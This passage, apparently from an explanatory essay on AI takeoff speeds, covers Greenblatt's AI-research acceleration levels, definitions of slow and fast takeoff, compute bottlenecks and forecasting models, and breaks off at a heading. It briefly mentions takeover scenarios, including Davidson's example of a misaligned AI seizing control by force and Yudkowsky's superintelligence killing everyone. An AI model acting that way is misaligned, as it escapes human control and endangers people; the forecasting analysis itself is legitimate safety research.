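# From AI that speeds up AI research to AI that makes human work obsolete: how far apart the levels lie, and what adoption delays do to their order

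## The capability levels and the question of their order

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own AI systems in their research to write code, run experiments and help build successor systems. Forecasters often describe where this leads in terms of capability levels. At the lowest level, AI makes an AI company's research staff several times as productive. At a higher level, AI beats the best human experts at practically everything a person can do at a computer, and at a still higher level it is far beyond any human. Human obsolescence, the point at which human labour no longer adds anything, comes somewhere along the way. Obsolescence is "cognitive" if this holds for work that people can do remotely, and "full" if it also holds for physical production.

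Forecasters disagree about how much time separates these levels. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which brings in investment and makes computing cheaper, and both lead to better AI. The passage from the first level to the last, usually called "takeoff", could take months if the loop is strong, or many years if it is weak or something holds it back.

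The spacing between levels matters because people can respond to a level only while it lasts. According to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a slower takeoff leaves more time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also gives safety researchers longer to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, which Davidson expects to be particularly useful. And it lets progress spread around the world, so that a single company or country is less likely to gain a decisive lead. Ajeya Cotra, writing for *Planned Obsolescence* (2026), gives the example of a six-month lead in AI, which is decisive if it turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. The drawback, Davidson notes, is that for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a slower takeoff means it arrives sooner, because the weaker systems before it do more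 to speed up the research.

### Greenblatt's levels

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a set of AI capability levels around New Year 2025 in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. His basic measure is research labour acceleration. An AI system gives an acceleration of Y if, for the purpose of making more powerful AI, it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run Y times faster. A system that gives an acceleration of three, for example, is a 3x AI.

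Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, measures how much AI speeds up a company's technical staff by means of a hypothetical trade. The staff would do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, but would give up all AI assistance. If the company would be indifferent between this trade and its present situation, its AI gives an acceleration of four. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls the same measure "serial researcher uplift".

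Under Greenblatt's conditions, the company may spend no more on running the AI than it spends on salaries, so a system can't qualify only because it uses an absurd amount of computing. The comparison is with staff who have only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. The baseline has to be fixed because otherwise each new system would be compared with staff who already use the previous one. The company uses the AI broadly, and people get a reasonable time to fit it into their work, for example six months. During that time, the AI gets no further fine-tuning, and no new techniques are used to draw more ability out of it. Greenblatt also excludes hardware research, calling this a pragmatic simplification.

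The measure covers labour only. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and staff who work five times faster do not get five times as many chips. The overall speed-up, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve when all inputs are counted, is therefore smaller than the labour acceleration. Greenblatt guessed that it would be roughly 1.6x for a 3x AI. He defined his levels by labour, rather than by the overall speed-up or the growth of effective compute (the amount of training computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms), because he wanted each level to describe the AI system as independently as possible of how scarce chips are. People who disagree about how much limited compute slows research can therefore still agree on what a 3x AI is.

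In his picture, a 3x AI feels about as smart as a weak junior engineer, someone in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires. It knows far more than such a person, works very fast, is very persistent, and is better at resolving software problems on its own. It also looks dumb in certain ways and occasionally does something really stupid. Staff save time partly by working closely with it, as programmers do in an AI code editor, and partly by giving it longer jobs on which it comes back to ask for help. A 10x AI feels like a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. It keeps the advantages in knowledge, speed and independence, and in some ways extends them, but it is still somewhat less robust than a human.

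The next level, top-expert-dominating AI (which Greenblatt abbreviates to TEDAI), is defined by performance against human experts rather than by an acceleration figure. Such an AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks that a person could do remotely, finishes them at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. The experts may again use only the AI of January 2023, because otherwise they could hand the task to the AI they are being compared with. Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost half as much as the experts. He relaxed this condition because he expected wages to fall and computing prices to rise once such systems existed, until employers hardly cared which of the two they hired. He found it very unclear how much acceleration such a system would give, perhaps more than thirtyfold, and he thought human help would no longer be relevant by then.

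The last level is very generally superhuman AI, which is qualitatively much more capable than humans in virtually all cognitive work. Greenblatt doesn't describe what this level would look like, except to say that everything becomes really hard to predict.

These descriptions are guesses, and the one for the 3x AI probably understates its intelligence. A commenter on the essay expected a 3x AI to be smarter than that, since o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, already felt plausibly like a hire at the 60th percentile. The estimate in Redwood Research's April 2026 essay supports this. It put the acceleration at Anthropic at about 1.55x, with low confidence, when the company already had models well beyond o3. It seems that you can't reliably judge how much a system speeds up research staff from how clever it sounds in conversation.

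Greenblatt had a similar worry about task length. A rival scheme, t-AGI, ranks systems by the length of the tasks they can handle, measured in human working time. He suggested conversions (four hours for a 3x AI, two days for a 10x AI, more than a year for top-expert-dominating AI) and put question marks after the first two, but he was not confident that length was the right measure. His later forecasts give some reason for that caution, since they suggest that a system can handle years-long tasks of one kind and still fall well short of replacing a research staff. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he expected that by the end of that year AI would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take humans years to decades, provided that the results were cheap and easy to check. Yet he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research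 by the end of 2028 below 50%.

### More than a year apart

Greenblatt expected a takeoff slow enough for 3x AI to come "more than a year" before very generally superhuman AI. He added that it was unclear how smoothly AI would move through the units of acceleration in between, and that adoption delays were a further complication.

This claim is modest because it concerns only the first and last levels. It would hold even if nothing much happened for fourteen months after 3x AI arrived and the remaining three levels then came within a few weeks of each other. It is also one person's expectation, and the essay does not argue for it. A year is also short given how loosely the definition fixes when a level is reached. If staff need six months to get the full benefit of a new system, half of the minimum gap may pass before the company's research runs at triple speed.

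The order in which AI reaches the capability levels is less uncertain than the spacing between them. A system that makes staff ten times as productive also makes them at least three times as productive, so AI cannot reach 10x before 3x, though a single new model could reach both at once. But people outside the company may see the levels, or feel their effects, in a different order.

### What counts as acceleration

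A commenter on Greenblatt's essay raised a problem with the definition. Companies train reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before they answer) with much help from earlier AI, which generates training data and grades the attempts. The commenter doubted that employees working at twice their normal speed, but without this help, could build an equally capable model on the same budget, and thought the training method might not work at all. If so, the model that OpenAI used to train its first reasoning system may already have provided an acceleration of more than two, which is not what readers understood by "2x AI".

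Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do, or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. For the near term he offered a narrower and more straightforward measure, which is how many times more productive AI makes research engineers, the people who write and run the code for experiments. Researchers could in principle measure this in uplift trials, experiments in which some people work with AI and others without. The reader replied that this measure could have the opposite problem, since an AI might help little with engineers' usual tasks and yet be so good at mass-producing training environments for other AI that progress sped up dramatically anyway. Another suggestion in the replies was to count a system if it either doubles the speed of ordinary staff work or makes overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast. The reader thought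 the imprecise definition good enough for the near future, which seems right. But the objection does matter when trying to say exactly when a level was reached, because a comparison with faster humans means less as AI does more work that no human ever did.

A second source of confusion is that "productivity" can refer to several different quantities. Redwood Research separates research labour acceleration from three others. The first is the factor by which a company would have to multiply its staff to match the effect of its AI. Multiplying the number of staff helps less than multiplying their speed by the same factor, so a factor of four in headcount is a much weaker claim than a factor of four in speed. The second is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This figure tends to be high because people with AI do low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.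 The third is the share of the work that AI does, such as the share of lines of code. This share is a poor guide to speed. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that half to nothing, the same mix of work goes at most twice as fast, even though AI writes all the code.

In 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift in the documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research could not tell which of these quantities the company meant. Under the strict reading, Anthropic would already have been past the 3x level, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely.

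Greenblatt later wished he had included AI that can fully automate AI research. He took this level from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, where it is called the superhuman AI researcher. It probably lies below top-expert-dominating AI. Leaving cost aside, a system that beats experts at everything can also do all AI research, but an AI could run a company's whole research programme and still trail human experts elsewhere because of weaknesses in, for instance, vision. The automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, is a lower level on the same path.

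Readers also questioned Greenblatt's definition of top-expert-dominating AI. Many jobs depend on experience that no outsider has, such as an engineer's knowledge of one particular factory. AI might need a month of instruction from that engineer before it could take over, so on a literal reading it would not reach this level until long after it had overtaken people in everything important. Greenblatt answered that he now sets such narrow experience aside and asks whether one would strictly prefer to hire the AI over any human expert. A second difficulty remains because AI abilities are uneven. A system that has caught up with experts on its worst task will be far ahead of them on most others. By the time AI formally reaches this level, much of the world may have been treating people as obsolete for a while.

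### What "slow takeoff" has meant

Greenblatt's "slow enough takeoff" uses a phrase that people have misunderstood before. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects more than a dozen meanings, and people who use the phrase in different senses can agree without realizing that they do.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between a roughly human-level system and strong superintelligence, which he defined as intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, governments have time to react and engineers can test each stronger system in turn. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* describe further markers that Bostrom placed between the start and end points.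 At one, the "crossover", most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself; at another, a single system is as capable as human civilisation.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, while the world economy now grows at around 3% a year. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore still involves unprecedented economic growth, and it can be over in a few years, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate.

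Christiano thought that weaker AI systems would already have changed the world before the most powerful ones arrived, because they would be easier to build and have nearly as large an impact. On the fast view as he described it, annual growth leaps from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, rejected this account of his position in a line-by-line reply. He expected no period of explosive growth, only growth of around 5% until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

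That answer exposes a weakness in the test. Barnett points out that Christiano's definitions allow a third possibility, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", where world output never doubles in a single year. Someone who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology would expect this outcome. But output never doubles in a year in Yudkowsky's scenario either, so the economic record would look the same in both cases until that scenario's last day.

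*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that the test can also mislead when AI improves steadily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the part of the economy driven by AI begins at 0.1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output is up by only about 22% after three years and about 75% after four, but after five it is more than four times its starting value. World output has then doubled within one year before doubling over any four-year interval, so Christiano's test classifies the takeoff as "fast", even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout.

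Davidson prefers to look at the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of four or more fast and ratios of two or less slow. In the historical data he uses, no ratio since 1100 exceeds three. His best guess in 2023 was a couple of ratios of three or four during the transition to advanced AI, followed by ratios slightly below two.

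The word "slow" causes part of the confusion. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* notes that many people use it to mean smooth. A smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because weaker AI systems help to build stronger ones throughout, whereas in an abrupt takeoff hardly anyone applies AI to AI research until near the end. A definition close to Christiano's, but without his economic threshold, fits the question of levels: a takeoff is slow if AI moves through the levels gradually enough that weaker systems change the world before the strongest arrive. A slow takeoff in this sense can still take only a few years.

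### Capability, impact and the dates of a level

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff, which the older definitions do not distinguish. Capability takeoff is how fast AI abilities grow as AI approaches and passes human level. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effects on the world grow. Bostrom's definition measures capability takeoff, and Christiano's measures impact takeoff.

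A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Regulation, safety worries and other obstacles may keep very capable AI out of the economy, and if they ease over decades, the impact will be slow even if the capabilities arrived quickly. Physical limits have a similar effect. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold as long as technology and the stock of machines and buildings stayed fixed. But if more advanced systems are adopted with shorter delays than weaker ones were, their effects arrive closer together and impact grows faster than capability. In Davidson's extreme example, regulation blocks nearly all economic use of AI until a misaligned system takes control by force.

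Cotra contrasts fast and slow takeoffs by their effects on physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft, because these better show how a takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies. In the classic fast view, AI that automates research improves itself to an extraordinary level within months, while the physical world hardly changes. Technologies that would have taken people centuries then arrive in weeks or days. In the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chipmaking. The feedback is more gradual, and people see physical signs of it before AI can do all the work of scientists. Even in Cotra's slow takeoff, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

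Each level involves at least four separate dates. The first is when a company finishes training a system with the necessary ability. The second is when the company's own staff have put it to work. The third is when the company releases it to customers, and the time from the end of training to release is the release delay. The fourth is when people in general use it productively, and the time from release to that point is the adoption delay. Claude Mythos Preview had reached only the second date in April 2026, when Anthropic's staff were using it but the company had no plan to release it to the public. Redwood Research complained that outsiders had almost nothing beyond Anthropic's own brief statements from which to judge how much the model sped up research.

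A system reaches one of Greenblatt's levels if it *would* give the stated acceleration after some months of integration. The level is therefore dated to when the system exists, and the company's research speeds up later. Davidson similarly counts AI as able to perform a task "readily" if organisations that made it a priority could profitably make the necessary adjustments within one year. Both conventions are sensible ways to describe what a system can do, but they mean that a level can exist for months before anyone could measure its full effect, even inside the company.

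A hypothetical timetable shows how adoption delays can change the order. A company finishes training a 3x AI in January of the first year. Its staff use it to full effect by July, it goes on sale the following January, and most businesses need two more years to make good use of it. The same company finishes training a very generally superhuman AI in July of the second year, when the 3x AI has been on sale for only six months. The two systems are finished eighteen months apart, so Greenblatt's expectation holds, but the far stronger system exists a year and a half before the weaker one is in wide productive use.

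## Theory: how far faster research labour speeds up AI progress

A 3x AI raises the overall pace of progress by less than a factor of three, for two reasons. First, part of an AI company's progress comes from buying more and better chips, and faster researchers do little to change that in the short run. Second, the rest comes from better software, meaning everything apart from raw computing power: model designs, training methods, data, and the tools around a model. Faster researchers can improve software more quickly, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits the gain.

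The size of these two losses largely determines how close together the capability levels arrive. If a 3x AI nearly doubles the pace of progress, the company reaches 10x AI much sooner, and the 10x AI then brings the next level forward by even more. The levels stay almost as far apart as they would be without AI's help if the 3x AI adds only a fifth to the pace.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Since effective compute is a product, the growth rates of computing power and software efficiency add up. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt assumes that software supplies two-fifths of AI progress and that only this part speeds up. His estimate amounts to the following formula:

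overall speed-up = s[1 + (L − 1)(1 − t)] + (1 − s)

L is the labour acceleration, s is the share of progress due to software (2/5), and t is the fraction of the extra speed that a company loses because it lacks the compute to match. The last term, 1 − s, is the part of progress that continues at its old pace.

For a 3x AI with no loss, the formula gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 = 1.8. Greenblatt thinks around 25% of the extra speed is lost, so software improves 2.5 times as fast and overall progress is 1.6 times as fast. For a 10x AI, he gives an overall speed-up of about 3.2. He doesn't state the loss, but it works out at about 39%. The loss rises because compute gets scarcer relative to labour with each further doubling of labour speed. Greenblatt compares this to tax brackets. In his figures, the loss is 25% of the extra speed between L = 1 and L = 3, and about 43% between L = 3 and L = 10.

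He also mentions a simpler rule, which is to take the square root of L as the software speed-up.

| Assumption about compute | Overall speed-up, 3x AI | Overall speed-up, 10x AI |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Greenblatt's loss (25%, then about 39%) | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Loss of 50% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Square root of L | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Greenblatt also calls the square root a reasonable starting guess, but it is much more pessimistic than his main estimate. It implies losses of 63% at 3x and 76% at 10x, both above even his 50% case. The two rules are fairly close at 3x. At 10x, progress that would normally take two years takes seven and a half months under the square root and thirteen months under the other rule.

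The speed-up also depends on how much of AI progress comes from software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that allow a rough check of this share. In one, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, while the compute used for training grows four- to fivefold. Software's share of the combined growth is then about 42%, close to Greenblatt's figure. A newer estimate in the paper puts the efficiency gain for the whole software stack at tenfold per year. Software's share would then be about 60%, and the speed-up from a 3x AI would be 1.9 instead of 1.6.

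The formula also holds only if computing power keeps growing at its present rate. If that growth stopped, the 1 − s term would disappear. A 3x AI would then give 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, which means that tripling the speed of the company's staff would only keep progress at its earlier rate.

### When labour cannot replace compute

A percentage loss is a convenient shortcut, but it doesn't explain why compute holds research back or whether the gain has a ceiling. Economists usually approach this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for another. With a high σ, researchers who are short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. With a σ of zero they can't make up for it at all. If compute stays fixed and labour becomes L times as fast, software progress speeds up by

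[a + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is the weight of compute in research. The table gives the software speed-up when compute and labour have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | L = 3 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double the pace of software progress. Software accounts for only two-fifths of AI progress, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1.4x, which is less than Greenblatt expects from a 3x AI. If compute's weight is reduced to one-fifth, the ceiling rises to 5x for software and 2.6x overall. The speed-up has a ceiling if and only if the elasticity is below 1.

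When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula reduces to L^(1−a), so Greenblatt's square root is the case where labour and compute have equal weights. His main estimate is close to the same formula with a labour weight slightly above 0.8. His two guesses therefore differ in how much weight they give labour relative to compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also starts by assuming an elasticity of 1 between scientists and compute.

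Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. Whitfill and Wu gathered headcounts, wages, training compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years, and regressed the ratio of research compute to staff on the ratio of wages to compute prices. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

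Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. Experiments at close to the scale of the best models need more compute as those models grow, so a company can own many more chips than before and still run no more of these experiments. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of computing fell. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

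Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant, which they concede could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio itself may be far off, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The high estimate is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices, and drops to 0.89 under a different method. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that determines whether there is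 a ceiling.

How much compute limits AI research depends mainly on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, compute holds them back much less. A commenter in a debate about *AI 2027* argued that better judgement could also greatly improve how well compute is used. He guesses that the best employee at an AI company gets ten times as much out of a given amount of compute as the median employee. By naive extrapolation, an AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would use compute a hundred times better than the best employee. Nobody has measured this, and the extrapolation goes well outside the human range, but someone who expects a weak compute bottleneck has to believe something like this.

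### Amdahl's law and weak links

Staff work can also have bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together goes 1/[(1 − p) + p/k] times as fast. Even if k is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). So an AI that gives an acceleration of three must take over at least two-thirds of the staff's work, and an acceleration of ten requires at least nine-tenths, unless staff change the mix of tasks they do.

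Steve Newman's essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this law to the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2027* forecasts that a superhuman coder will make AI research 5 times as fast, a superhuman AI researcher 25 times and later systems 250 to 2,000 times. Newman points out that such large factors require nearly everything to speed up. AI research includes many activities besides experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some will be harder to automate than others. He gives an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 and moderately better at 40, but no real help with the last 10, then at least 1% of the work stays at human speed and research can go at most 100 times as fast.

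The forecasters had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that AI could more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments, even if it did not make experiments run any faster. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire long after it can run them.

A commenter made the more damaging reply that the milestones in *AI 2027* already refer to the weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold up the work, and it runs about 30 times as fast as a person. In Newman's example, even the ten stubborn activities would then go 30 times as fast, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000.

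Newman accepted this, and said he had applied Amdahl's law mainly because he misunderstood the milestones. His real disagreement was about how long it takes to reach them. That seems right, but bottlenecks still matter, because a milestone that requires AI to master the hardest activity can't be reached until AI does so.

Greenblatt's lower levels, by contrast, measure the total benefit to the company and set no minimum for any particular skill. A system can qualify as a 3x AI while being useless for a third of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a 3x AI could therefore arrive early and be followed by a long wait. If a tenth of the work remains unautomated, the company's acceleration cannot exceed about tenfold, however good AI becomes at the rest.

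Amdahl's law is too strict in assuming that research needs its activities in fixed proportions. A team with unusually good data analysis, for example, can get by with somewhat fewer experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models research as many tasks that can partly substitute for one another. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending.

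If those machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need things like microscopes and buildings, the limit would be 1.44 times. The limit is much higher if AI also takes over human tasks. Infinitely capable machines could make research 4 times as fast if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. Under Amdahl's law, the limits in these two cases would be only 2 and 15 times.

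Either way, most of the acceleration comes late. By Jones's formula, automating half of the human tasks lets research go up to 9 times as fast, and moving from 90% to 99% raises the limit another hundredfold. These upper bounds use illustrative parameters, and Jones is writing about research in general. He expects enormous gains where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest gains where experiments dominate. AI research involves a good deal of both thinking and experiments.

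Much then depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates this from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow the same distribution as those of METR's test tasks, with many short ones and a long tail. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needed humans.

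Combining this with Amdahl's law gives a crude estimate of the spacing between levels. If the human share shrinks by 60% with every doubling, the limit on the speed-up grows by a factor of 2.5. Going from a limit of 3 to a limit of 10 then takes 1.3 doublings, or about six months, and going from 3 to 30 takes about eleven months. Over the range that Tadepalli considers plausible for the task distribution, going from 3 to 10 takes between four and fourteen months. These times are probably too short, because METR's tasks are self-contained software problems with clear solutions. Newman complains that such benchmarks leave out the messier parts of research, which are likely to be automated last.

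### Returns to research effort

Once AI can do all the research, human labour no longer limits progress, but progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. But better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two effects in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

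They illustrate the contest with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If instead each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and every later one is shorter still. Taken literally, the model then implies infinite efficiency after eight months. Progress accelerates if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the one before.

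Eth and Davidson measure how research effort affects software progress with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even without additional hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down, though it can be very fast for a while. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in slightly under a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

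Researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. Forethought reports Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Tadepalli lists a later estimate of 1.89 for language models. Most of these estimates are above 1, but many of their ranges include values below it. The estimates also mostly describe how efficiently companies can train models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can operate them.

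A more basic problem arises if labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that, with fixed compute, progress can then accelerate without limit only if existing software makes further improvements so much easier that progress would take off even with a constant number of human researchers. They find this fairly implausible, because software progress would then have been accelerating without help from AI. A high r estimated from workforce growth doesn't solve this problem, since compute for experiments was growing over the same years.

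Forethought answers that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because the same efficiency gain also increases the effective size of the next frontier model. Here too, the dispute is about whether experiments have to grow with frontier models.

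Tadepalli drops the assumption of full automation and lets AI take over research gradually. In his model, both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks) have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, humans remain the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The return on each has to exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52).

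Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not a probability, since the simulations only sample the spread of published inputs. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. But his model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the experiment bottleneck, which could only make an explosion harder.

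### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Estimates of r concern what happens once AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues look for a condition that applies now, while AI is still helping human researchers. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They trace one round of a loop in which more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. If the product of these three responses is greater than 1, each round adds more than the last.

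They put the first response at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the second at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third response, how much each additional point on the index adds to research effort, then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

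The evidence on that third response is thin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. If AI now made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the company reports, the gain would be about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider fourfold very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55x would imply less than 3% per point. For the average gain over those 16 points to reach the threshold, AI would have had to raise research effort roughly tenfold.

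However, an average can hide a steep recent rise, and they think the return per point is increasing. If the acceleration from AI rose from 1.5x to 3x within four points of the index, the gain would be about 17% per point, just above the threshold. The gain in total research effort would be smaller, because labour is only one of its inputs. So the calculation is decent evidence against a self-sustaining loop over the past year and a half, but much weaker evidence about the period in which a company first reaches 3x AI.

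A loop that sustains itself for a time may still stop. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, and the neglected ones then become the bottleneck. Some improvements also have low limits. If the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. In both cases, the growth spurt ends before AI reaches the highest levels. The best new algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, so a company has to wait for more chips before it can benefit from them.

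### From 3x AI to obsolescence

An invented example shows how much the spacing between levels depends on the assumptions about compute. Suppose that, at the normal pace of progress, 10x AI would come two years after 3x AI, and human cognitive obsolescence two years after that. Suppose also that each system's speed-up stays constant until the next level arrives.

| Assumption about compute | 3x AI to 10x AI | 10x AI to obsolescence | Total |
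|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 13 months | 5 months | 19 months |
| Greenblatt's loss | 15 months | 7.5 months | 22.5 months |
| Square root of L | 19 months | 13 months | 31 months |
| Elasticity of 0.5, equal weights | 20 months | 18 months | 38 months |

The totals under the most and least favourable assumptions differ by a factor of two. They also grow or shrink in proportion to the four years, which is the other big unknown. With Greenblatt's losses, 3x AI comes less than a year before obsolescence only if the two are less than about 26 months of normal progress apart. The true times would be somewhat shorter than in the table, since AI keeps improving between the levels. With strong substitution, the second step takes well under half as long as the first, but with weak substitution (an elasticity of 0.5) the two steps take nearly the same time, because a 10x AI hardly speeds up research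 more than a 3x AI does.

Returns to research effort (r) matter less for the interval before full automation of AI research than for the one after it. If r is well above 1, full automation could lead to very generally superhuman AI within months, but a high r does little to shorten the earlier period, when people still do an essential part of the work. The likely result is a long early period followed by several levels in quick succession. If r is below 1, the later levels are further apart.

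Obsolescence also requires AI to be better than people at much more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones speed up further AI progress. AI could therefore pass quickly through the research levels on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and remain mediocre at work where good data are scarce. In a comment on Newman's essay, an *AI 2027* author argued against a long delay. He said that the skills an AI needs to manage long research projects should carry over to other fields, and that once it learns from fewer examples than people need, it can pick up the missing knowledge quickly. He admitted that the forecast had not justified this step thoroughly. If he is right, obsolescence follows soon after the automation of AI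 research. Otherwise, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher for years while people elsewhere still had work that AI could not do.

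## Forecasting models: the computed time between levels

Several forecasters have used assumptions like these to build models that compute the time between the levels. Tom Davidson published an economic model in 2023. The AI Futures Project published a simpler forecast with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It replaced that forecast in December 2025 with a more detailed model, which it has updated during 2026. The three models compute the time between different pairs of levels, so a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean a faster takeoff.

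### Davidson's takeoff model

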